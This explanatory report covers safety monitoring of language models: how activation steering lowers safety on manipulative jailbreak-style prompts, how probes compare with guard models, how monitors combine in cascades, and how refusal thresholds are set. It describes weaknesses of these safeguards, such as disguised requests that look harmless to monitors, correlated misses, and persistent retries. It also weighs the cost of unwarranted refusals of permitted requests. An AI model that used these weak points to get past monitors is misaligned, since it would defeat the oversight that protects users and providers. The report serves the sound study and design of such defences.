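Most of these safety results come from plainly worded harmful requests, but people who want harmful answers often use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested how five steering methods affect responses to such prompts in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the results below, the training data for every method included harmful requests paired with refusals, to preserve warranted refusals.

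The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Each range covers the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, unsteered | Plain, steered | Manipulative prompts, unsteered | Manipulative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.50 |

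Most of the changes in safety on plain requests were small, and some were improvements, but safety fell on manipulative prompts in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that steering was safe.

Goyal and Daumé trace the problem to the activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations for manipulatively worded harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than those for plainly harmful requests were. Steering makes the model more willing to answer any request in that region, including the disguised harmful ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts by 21 points and still reduced its safety on manipulative prompts by 19 points. Disturbing the activations may make a model less safe even when it doesn't make the model more helpful.

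One reply is that all five methods steered every request, and that a conditional method would do less damage. The best evidence for this comes from Jiang and colleagues, who ran the activation-energy method on Llama-3.1-8B against four sets of manipulative prompts. The share of prompts that succeeded fell on all four sets, from 65.4% to 28.9% on one, from 53.3% to 37.2% on another that appears to come from the same collection Goyal and Daumé used, and only from 22.3% to 21.9% on a third. Goyal and Daumé found the opposite on the same model. A likely reason for the difference is that the energy network learns from harmful answers as well as wrongful refusals, so it can push a request back towards refusal.

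That result supports one method on one model, and its developers acknowledge that the method may not adapt to kinds of manipulation missing from its training data. The result provides little evidence about methods that simply switch steering on or off. If a disguised request looks harmless in the activations, a switch based on those activations will probably misclassify it too. Goyal and Daumé similarly point out that tuning steering on known manipulative prompts may not protect against new ones.

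The other reply is to let steering make some mistakes and have an independent check catch them before the user sees the answer. The check could read the activations from an unsteered run, or it could be a separate model that reads only the text. It should not be a probe that reads the steered activations, since steering may have changed the signal the probe looks for.

No published test appears to combine steering with such a check. As a rough calculation, suppose that out of 100 manipulative prompts, an unsteered model gives harmful answers to 45 and a steered one to 70, roughly the change in Llama-3.1-8B. A check that stops 80% of harmful answers would let through 9 from the unsteered model and 14 from the steered one. To let through only 9 from the steered model, it would have to stop 87%. The manipulation in these prompts would already have worked on the model, and Karne's finding that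 pairs of monitors often miss the same requests suggests that some of the prompts would get past the check as well.

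## Probes compared with separate guard models

When nobody is steering a model, a developer could monitor it with a probe or a guard model. The choice affects what monitoring costs, who can do it, and which harmless requests the system blocks by mistake.

### Who can read the activations

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, and for closed models such as Claude and Gemini, that is normally the provider. A company that builds a product on Claude receives only text, so it has to either rely on Anthropic's probes, which it can't inspect or adjust, or run its own guard model. The guard model could identify a refusal that looks unwarranted, but the company couldn't steer Claude towards an answer. It could only ask the user for more context or send the request to another model.

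Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can use probes on it. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes that the Chinese company Ant Group has published for 29 such models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These probes may be better suited to blocking harmful answers than to reversing wrongful refusals. The report's tests score a request by averaging over the tokens of the model's reply, so if the model refuses, the score may partly reflect the refusal instead of the request.

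One guard model can check text from any number of models, while a probe works only with the model it was trained on. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that even updates to that model shift a probe's false-positive rate, while hardly changing its AUROC.

But probes are quick to replace. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect breaches of written regulations, using ten pairs of examples for each of nine models. AUROC ranged from 0.948 to 0.962. Choosing a layer and a threshold required more labelled examples, but guard models typically train on tens of thousands or more.

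### What each costs to run

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation required for a probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. Each number takes one multiplication and one addition, so the probe performs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

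The measured delays from probes are also small. Ant Group's probe added less than 0.5% to the time per token, and running it on the prompt as well added about 1% to 2% to the wait for the first token. Sadhu and colleagues timed three guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at 32 to 45 milliseconds per case. A probe loses much of its advantage if the protected model hasn't already processed the text, because getting the activations then requires running that model.

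Guard models that write out their reasoning take even more computation. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained a guard to reach its verdict without writing out its reasoning. It ran about 19 times faster than the original on single requests and about 11 times faster in batches of 50, with similar accuracy on standard safety tests.

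### Training a probe to raise fewer false alarms

Anthropic's probe scores a reply as the model writes it, and a single high score is enough to trigger action, so a reply of 1,000 tokens gives the probe about 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the probe's training that reduce false alarms.

One is the sliding average already described, which averages the logits (the totals that go into the sigmoid function) over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one stray token has a logit of 8. The stray token alone would score 0.9997, but the average logit is −1.375, which gives a score of 0.20. A harmful passage usually has high logits on many neighbouring tokens, so its average stays high.

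The other change concerns the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Each label covers a whole exchange between user and model, and a harmful exchange often has a harmless opening. If every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens with the highest averaged logits:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

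Here zₜ is the averaged logit at token t, y is the label, and ℓ is the prediction penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high logits.

Suppose an exchange has only three scored positions, with logits of −3, −2 and 3. The weights are about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, which give these losses:

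| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.74 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.07 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss barely penalises the low scores at the start, which are probably right. But the high score at the end is a false alarm if the exchange is harmless, and the loss penalises it almost three times as heavily as equal weighting does.

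Each change improved detection, and combining them improved it most. Cunningham and colleagues set every version to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the improvement appeared as fewer missed harmful exchanges. A developer could instead reduce false alarms by raising the threshold until detection fell back to its old level.

*SingProbe Technical Report* provides some independent support for the method. It compares probes with the same design and training data but different training objectives. Anthropic's objective raised the AUROC for individual tokens to 0.948, from 0.923 with equal weighting. It didn't reduce false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, but the probe flagged only about 0.01% of replies to those prompts with either objective.

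Anthropic's finished probe almost matched a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 at catching harmful exchanges about weapons. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, even though both monitors had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

### Ordinary traffic and hard negatives

Google DeepMind's results show how much the comparison depends on the requests. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompted language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the probes' thresholds using a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The hard negatives were harmless security questions that could be mistaken for such requests, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

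| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% |
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
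| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 parts | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short harmful requests, so their false alarms on short prompts are directly comparable. The probe flagged fewer than half as many hard negatives, but more than twice as many ordinary prompts. Which one interrupts users less depends on the traffic. If a share s of the allowed requests are hard negatives, the two monitors have equal false-positive rates when

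0.7(1 − s) + 6.71s = 0.3(1 − s) + 14.09s,

which gives s ≈ 5%. Flash would make fewer false alarms on a general chatbot, where security questions are rare, and the probe would make fewer on a service for security professionals. This assumes that the test prompts are representative, and the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding.

Developers can also adjust the probe's threshold. Flash returned just a verdict, so the researchers could change its behaviour only by rewriting its prompt. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

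Simple probes failed almost completely on long inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 100 harmful tokens have a logit of 10 and the other 900,000 have a logit of −2, the harmful tokens raise the average logit by only about 0.001. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the small weights on so many harmless tokens can add up and outweigh the harmful ones.

The MultiMax probe has the opposite problem of flagging too many harmless prompts. It computes several learned scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the input, and adds those values together. The version with 20 scores caught every long harmful prompt but also flagged 82% of long harmless ones, because a very long input is likely to contain some token with a high value.

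The selected probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ)

Each sum runs over the ten tokens ending at t. The probe computes both the value vⱼ and the weight αⱼ from the activations at token j. A long input therefore doesn't dilute the effect of a harmful passage, and a stray high value has less effect.

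Training the attention probe on long inputs also cut its misses on them, to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Guard models can also do poorly on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three language models, missed 55% of the long harmful prompts.

A guard model that rarely flags ordinary prompts can still flag many harmless ones that sound dangerous. In Ant Group's tests, WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters, flagged 0.32% of ordinary questions, most of them about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues found that it flagged 75% of the harmless prompts they took from OR-Bench.

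Changing the type of probe doesn't necessarily make it better at separating harmful requests from legitimate ones. The first probes Schwarz tested on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests flagged most of the legitimate ones. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same activations, flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Two classifiers that used only the words of the requests flagged 66% and 80% of the legitimate ones, so the weakness is not specific to activations.

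### Whether monitors apply the written policy

A monitor meant to catch unwarranted refusals should change its verdict when the policy changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether monitors do this, using written regulations and descriptions of cases that complied with or broke them.

A probe on Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC of 0.952 when its input included both the rule and the case. The AUROC was 0.955 when the researchers deleted the rule and retrained the probe, and replacing the rule with one from an unrelated field gave the same result. The AUROC fell to 0.563 when they deleted the case instead. The probe had apparently learned to recognise cases that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

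To rule out such shortcuts, they also built 200 sets of two rules and two cases. In one set, the first rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. One case involves a personal account with $2,500, which breaks the rule, and the other involves an institutional account with $2,500, which doesn't. The second rule swaps the two limits, so both verdicts reverse. A monitor has to combine the rule with the case to get all four verdicts right, which random guessing would do 6.25% of the time.

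| Monitor | Sets with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 1% |
| Best probe trained on these sets | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 74% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard use fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so their failure is unsurprising. Latent Policy Guard does take a written policy, but it changed its verdict only 7% of the time when the researchers replaced a rule that a case had broken with one that permitted it. Yet it correctly identified the applicable clause in more than 90% of cases.

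The reasoning result comes from just 40 of the 200 sets, and the rules test logic more strictly than most safety policies do. The audit also didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over the policy it receives. Still, a developer who edits a fast guard's written policy shouldn't assume that its decisions will change. An easy check is to swap in a permissive rule and see whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the developer can retrain the monitor on examples labelled under the new policy, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier, or use a guard that reasons.

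Activations may also give probes little information that isn't already in the text. Mishra and colleagues trained text classifiers on the same examples as their probes. In all 15 models, a classifier based on word counts ranked harmful requests better than the original Latent Guard did. Other probes that read the end of the request did about as well as classifiers based on sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning. A probe may still be the better choice because it needs so little compute.

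### Combining a probe with a guard

During a trial of Anthropic's cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 escalated and 50 marked for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

The final decision uses both monitors:

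z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the guard gives −4, the total is −0.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.33. The guard's logit can therefore outweigh a mildly positive logit from the probe. However, the guard can't correct the probe's misses, because it doesn't run on exchanges that the probe scores below the first threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier ones. They report compute relative to the previous generation, which used separate guards for requests and replies.

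| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One guard reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Most of the reduction in compute comes from the first stage, because a small guard that reads all traffic used about 77% of the compute in the cascade without probes. But the cascade without probes refused 14 fewer exchanges per 100,000. The figures include warranted refusals, and the systems guarded different models, so the extra 14 may not be mistakes. Still, the figures don't show that adding a probe reduced unwarranted refusals. The paper contrasts its 0.05% rate with a published rate of 0.38% for the older system, but the rates in the table are much closer.

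The new system also had fewer serious failures per attempt in safety testing, with one in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the older cascade without probes. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, so the difference could easily be chance, and the saving in compute is the best-supported result.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, by contrast, the probe passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. Sending many more made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash for very low and very high scores. This design gives less protection against unwarranted refusals, since the language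 model never checks harmless requests that the probe scores very high.

A combination can beat both of its parts if they make different mistakes. Suppose two equally good monitors give harmful requests scores that are on average two standard deviations above those of harmless ones, with normally distributed noise. If the correlation between their noise is ρ, averaging their scores increases the separation from 2 to

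2 / √((1 + ρ)/2).

The true signal stays the same, while some of the noise cancels out.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 37% | 24% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.9 | 39% | 22% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.5 | 49% | 15% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0 | 69% | 6% |

A guard and a probe plausibly make somewhat different mistakes, because the guard's input is text and the probe's input is another model's activations on that text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the larger guard's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller guard's, even though all three were trained on similar data. Averaging the larger guard's scores with the probe's also missed fewer harmful exchanges than averaging them with the smaller guard's. They chose the averaging weights on the test data, which makes the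 result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

Karne found much smaller gains with general-purpose guards. The test used 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were less explicit. Gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of them, the fewest of any single monitor, while the two probes and Latent Guard each missed 259 to 270. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, only one of the 21 pairs of monitors beat gpt-oss-safeguard when their scores were averaged, and it missed 133 requests. Combining all seven monitors left 184 requests undetected.

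The monitors in Karne's study often missed the same requests, and some were much weaker than the best one, which probably explains the difference. In the example above, if the second monitor had a separation of only 0.5, averaging it equally with the first would reduce the separation to about 1.8, even if their noise were independent.

Neither study shows whether a guard would be a good second check on refusals that a probe classifies as unwarranted. Both measured overlap on harmful requests, which shows how often the pair might release something dangerous. To estimate how many unwarranted refusals the pair would leave in place, a provider also needs to know how often both monitors wrongly flag the same allowed requests. If a probe flags 5% of allowed requests and a guard flags 2%, both flag 0.1% when their errors are independent, but 2% when the probe also flags every request the guard wrongly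 flags. The overlap could be large on hard negatives, because alarming wording can cause both to flag an allowed request.

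## Choosing a threshold when the two errors have different costs

Even with a better monitor, a developer has to choose the score at which the system refuses. With a lower threshold, the system catches more harmful requests but also refuses more allowed ones. The right choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other and on how rare harmful requests are.

### The rule for a single request

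Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, which here means that the policy disallows it. Let C_false be the cost of refusing an allowed request and C_miss the cost of answering a disallowed one. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and answering has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Refusing is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

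Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for classifiers in general. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The system should then refuse a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 0.2% chance of harm is above the threshold.

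Each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C_miss is the harm from answering a disallowed request minus the harm from refusing it. If the user could get the same help from another model, C_miss is small, however dangerous the subject. Elkan warns that people who estimate costs one at a time often measure them from different baselines.

The harm from each error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 to the bank. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it exceeds 2.1%. A provider can likewise set a much lower threshold for blocking answers about biological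 weapons than for blocking insults.

### Including the base rate

The probability p combines the evidence in a request with the base rate π, the share of all requests that are harmful. A likelihood ratio (LR) measures the evidence alone. It is the number of times more common a given score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Bayes' theorem links the three:

p / (1 − p) = LR × π / (1 − π).

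The system should therefore refuse when

LR > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π.

If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as an unwarranted refusal and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the right-hand side is 9,999/1,000, so the system should refuse only if the evidence favours harm by more than about 10 to 1. If one request in 50 is harmful, the right-hand side is 0.049, so the system should refuse unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than about 20 to 1. Two services with the same monitor and the same costs can therefore need very different thresholds because they receive different shares of harmful requests.

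A probe's score can be converted to a likelihood ratio. If the probe is calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a score of s corresponds to a ratio of s / (1 − s), so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a score of about 0.91. This assumes that each kind of request looks the same in use as in training.

Many classifiers rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, and for these Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes one way to add up the cost of all errors on labelled validation data at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Validation data for safety monitors usually contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does, so the developer also has to reweight the two kinds of error to match the real base rate.

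### Why most flags are wrong

Precision, the share of flags that are right, falls as harmful requests become rarer:

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it flags 90 harmful and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The same monitor looks excellent on a test set where harmful requests are more common.

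| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 8% |

Published tests tend to use base rates near the top of this table or above it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's misbehaviour, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%, a figure taken from the rate of malicious user queries. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the proportion of hard negatives among the harmless sessions.

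When harm is rare, the false-positive rate matters much more to precision than the detection rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a computer network where 2 in 100,000 events belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches every intrusion and flags one in 100,000 harmless events has a precision of 66%. Lowering its detection rate to 70% reduces the precision only to 58%.

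A threshold can be right even when precision is low. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal, the monitor with 8% precision prevents harm equivalent to 90,000 unwarranted refusals and causes 1,000. Its threshold may even be too high. The developer should keep lowering it as long as each additional harmful request caught adds fewer than 1,000 unwarranted refusals. That ratio depends on the requests near the threshold, which are much less likely to be harmful than the average flagged request.

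Precision matters when people review the flags. Axelsson argues that operators learn to ignore alarms when most of them are false, and thinks that even half being false would be too many.

### Fixing the false-positive rate

Developers often avoid estimating how bad each kind of error is by choosing the false-positive rate they can tolerate and accepting whatever detection rate results. Cunningham and colleagues set classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attempts to get harmful answers about weapons succeeded against their best probe.

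*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results in the same form for a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A single detection rate can therefore make a monitor look worse than it is if most of the cases it misses are less serious.

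This approach is practical because ordinary conversations are plentiful, while real examples of serious misuse are scarce. It also gives users a predictable rate of interruptions. But the developer never has to say how many unwarranted refusals they would accept to prevent one miss, and the same 0.1% false-positive rate could be too strict for insults and too lax for nerve agents.

### Weighting the two error rates

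The other common method is to choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates. Kramár and colleagues weight false positives on ordinary requests at 50, misses at 5 and false positives on hard negatives at 2. It seems odd for a safeguard against cyberattacks to weight a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The explanation is that the weights apply to rates, and the two rates are shares of very different numbers of requests. The expected cost per request is

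(1 − π) × C_false × false-positive rate + π × C_miss × false-negative rate.

The weight on each rate therefore combines the cost of an error with how common that kind of request is. Setting the ratio of the two weights to 50/5 gives

C_miss / C_false = (5/50) × (1 − π) / π.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the weights imply that a miss is 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,000, times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. Kramár and colleagues don't publish the base rate, so the ratio implied by their weights could be quite different. It would be about 100 if one request in 1,000 were harmful, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 were.

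Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 on misses, which would imply a cost ratio of about 200 at the same base rate. With this lighter weight, the false-positive rate of the probe they selected fell from 0.7% to 0.21% on ordinary short prompts, and its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. In a million requests with 100 attacks, that is about 4,900 fewer unwarranted flags and 8 more misses, so the lighter weight is better only if a miss is less bad than roughly 600 unwarranted refusals. They chose the heavier weight because they considered the miss rates under the lighter one extremely high. On attacks that another model had disguised, for instance, the miss rate was 70% with the lighter weight and 42% with the heavier one.

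If refusing a security student is as bad as refusing anyone else, the weight of 2 on hard negatives fits a service that receives one hard negative for every 25 ordinary requests. On a service where a fifth of the allowed requests are hard negatives, the same weights would treat refusing one of them as about a sixth as bad as refusing an ordinary request. The weight of 2 affected only how the researchers scored the finished monitors. The validation data they used to choose thresholds contained no hard negatives, so the requests most at risk of an unwarranted refusal did not influence the thresholds.

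Researchers sometimes choose the threshold with the highest F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate. F1 does not include the costs of the two errors, and it changes with the share of harmful requests in the test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter placed in front of a language model, using 970 prompts of which about three-quarters are harmful. F1 for detecting harmful prompts was highest at a threshold of 0.60, but for the whole system's decisions, F1 averaged over harmful and safe prompts was highest at 0.74. The paper warns that the threshold with the highest F1 for classifying prompts may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable rate of unwarranted refusals.

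### Three actions and two thresholds

A system with a third option between answering and refusing needs two thresholds. Similarly, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) advises doctors to withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely enough, treat when it is likely enough, and order a test only in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

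Falling back to a weaker model can serve as the test. The costs below are invented and measured in units of one unwarranted refusal. They assume that the weaker model's answer is a fifth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, and that it gives a dishonest user a tenth of the dangerous help the stronger model would.

| Action | Cost if the request is allowed | Cost if it is disallowed |
|---|---|---|
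| Answer | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fall back | 0.2 | 100 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Fallback is cheaper than answering when

0.2(1 − p) + 100p < 1,000p, or p > 0.022%.

Refusing is cheaper than fallback when

1 − p < 0.2(1 − p) + 100p, or p > 0.79%.

With only two actions, the system would refuse every request with a probability of harm above 0.1%. With a fallback, it gives a weaker answer to requests between 0.022% and 0.79%. That avoids refusing the ones above 0.1%, but the others would otherwise have been answered in full. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the system falls back when the evidence favours harm by more than 2.2 to 1 and refuses when the ratio exceeds about 80 to 1.

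More generally, let f be the cost of the intermediate action for an allowed request and m its cost for a disallowed one. The two thresholds, written as odds p / (1 − p), are

f / (C_miss − m) and (C_false − f) / m.

Falling back to the weaker model is useful only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires f/C_false + m/C_miss < 1. In the example the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, well below 1, so the system should use the fallback between the two thresholds. If the weaker model gave 90% of the dangerous help, the sum would be 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the system should only answer or refuse.

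The same formulas apply to a second check, such as a hypothetical reviewer that wrongly refuses 10% of allowed requests and stops 80% of disallowed ones. If each review costs 0.01 units, then f = 0.11 and m ≈ 200, and the system should send the reviewer requests with between a 0.014% and a 0.44% probability of being disallowed. If each review costs 0.5 units, because a person does it and the user has to wait, the range shrinks to between 0.075% and 0.2%. Above about 0.7 units, review is never worthwhile.

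Anthropic's products use all three actions, depending on the type of risk in the flagged request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from any model. Opus 5 has no biology fallback, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at research that could create serious risk. Opus 5.5, which is more capable, does have one, which in terms of the rule means that C_miss rises with the model's ability.

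### The evidence needed to reverse a refusal

The cost rule also applies to a monitor that reverses refusals, but the base rate of harmful requests is much higher. Perhaps one in 10,000 of all requests is harmful, while the share might be 40% among those the model has refused, as in the earlier example of 5,000 refusals.

If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal, the system should release an answer only when the request has less than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the odds that the request is harmful start at 2 to 3, reaching that threshold takes evidence of about 670 to 1 that it is harmless. The monitor in that example releases answers to 80% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones, so its decision to release provides evidence of only 16 to 1.

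The monitor would release 24 good answers for each bad one, so automatic release is worthwhile only if a bad answer does less harm than 24 unwarranted refusals. If a bad answer is 1,000 times as harmful as an unwarranted refusal, the monitor's output could justify a second check but not automatic release.

### Harms with no known cost

The rule depends on C_miss, which nobody can estimate well for the worst harms. If a miss is a million times as costly as an unwarranted refusal and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the system should refuse unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than 100 to 1. Anthropic took a similar approach when it blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 because the cost of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

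A provider that is unsure how many times worse a harmful answer is than a wrongful refusal should average the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. An unlikely but extreme ratio can then dominate the average. If there is a 90% chance that the ratio is 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is a million, the average is about 101,000. The threshold is then about a hundred times lower than it would be for a ratio of 1,000, and no data exist to check the 10% guess.

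Critics could fairly object that the calculation only looks precise, since a large enough C_miss can justify refusing anything. C_false may also be much higher than one unit in biology, where some wrongful refusals would delay medical research. Setting C_false to the cost of irritating a user and C_miss to the cost of a pandemic determines the answer in advance. Still, the rule shows what would justify a looser threshold, such as evidence that the model adds little to what people can find elsewhere, or a monitor that better separates harmful from harmless requests.

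### Harm that takes many answers

Some harms require a series of answers, so Cunningham and colleagues count a serious failure only when one method gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight target questions. If a monitor misses 20% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least six of the eight is about 0.12%. If the same disguise works on either all eight questions or none, the chance is 20%. A provider that wrongly assumed independence could set its threshold far too high.

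Scoring the whole conversation or account can help. Two requests that each favour harm by 5 to 1 together favour it by 25 to 1 if the evidence is independent, which is enough to act on when neither request would be enough alone. But a toxicologist sends many alarming requests for the same innocent reason, so those requests aren't independent, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence of harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar problem in network security, where responding to every signal is costly because few users are hackers, but ignoring all signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for delaying the response. Anthropic already considers what it calls "account trust signals" when refining its safeguards for Opus 5.

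### Users who try again

If someone keeps repeating a harmful request, the model may eventually answer it and the monitor may eventually miss it. The monitor's miss rate for a single request therefore understates a persistent user's chance of getting a harmful answer. Refusing one attempt prevents little harm if a later one succeeds, so the provider has to judge the threshold over the whole series of attempts.

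Honest users also retry after a refusal, and Anthropic tells them that editing an earlier message first often helps. When it does, the wrongful refusal does less harm. A provider can make retries less useful to dishonest users by considering suspicion from earlier attempts when it judges later ones. It should also avoid random decisions near the threshold. Kramár and colleagues considered randomising how requests pass between their probe and a language model, but noted that people could exploit this by asking repeatedly.

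### Whether to set a hard limit on misses

A provider could instead fix the highest miss rate it will accept and then make false positives as rare as that limit allows. This is most attractive for catastrophic harms, because the provider doesn't have to quantify them. A limit is also easier for outsiders to check than estimates of how much harm each error does, and harder for a company to relax when users complain. Anthropic sets a similar priority in its early guidance on Fable 5, where it describes the safeguards as "tuned first for robustness" and accepts that they block some harmless technical work.

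However, a hard limit still implicitly gives misses a weight. The example here is a very good monitor that scores harmful requests four standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, with normally distributed noise. The last column is based on one harmful request in 10,000.

| Limit on misses | Harmless requests flagged | Extra flags for each extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|
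| 10% | 0.33% | – |
| 1% | 4.7% | about 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 150,000 |

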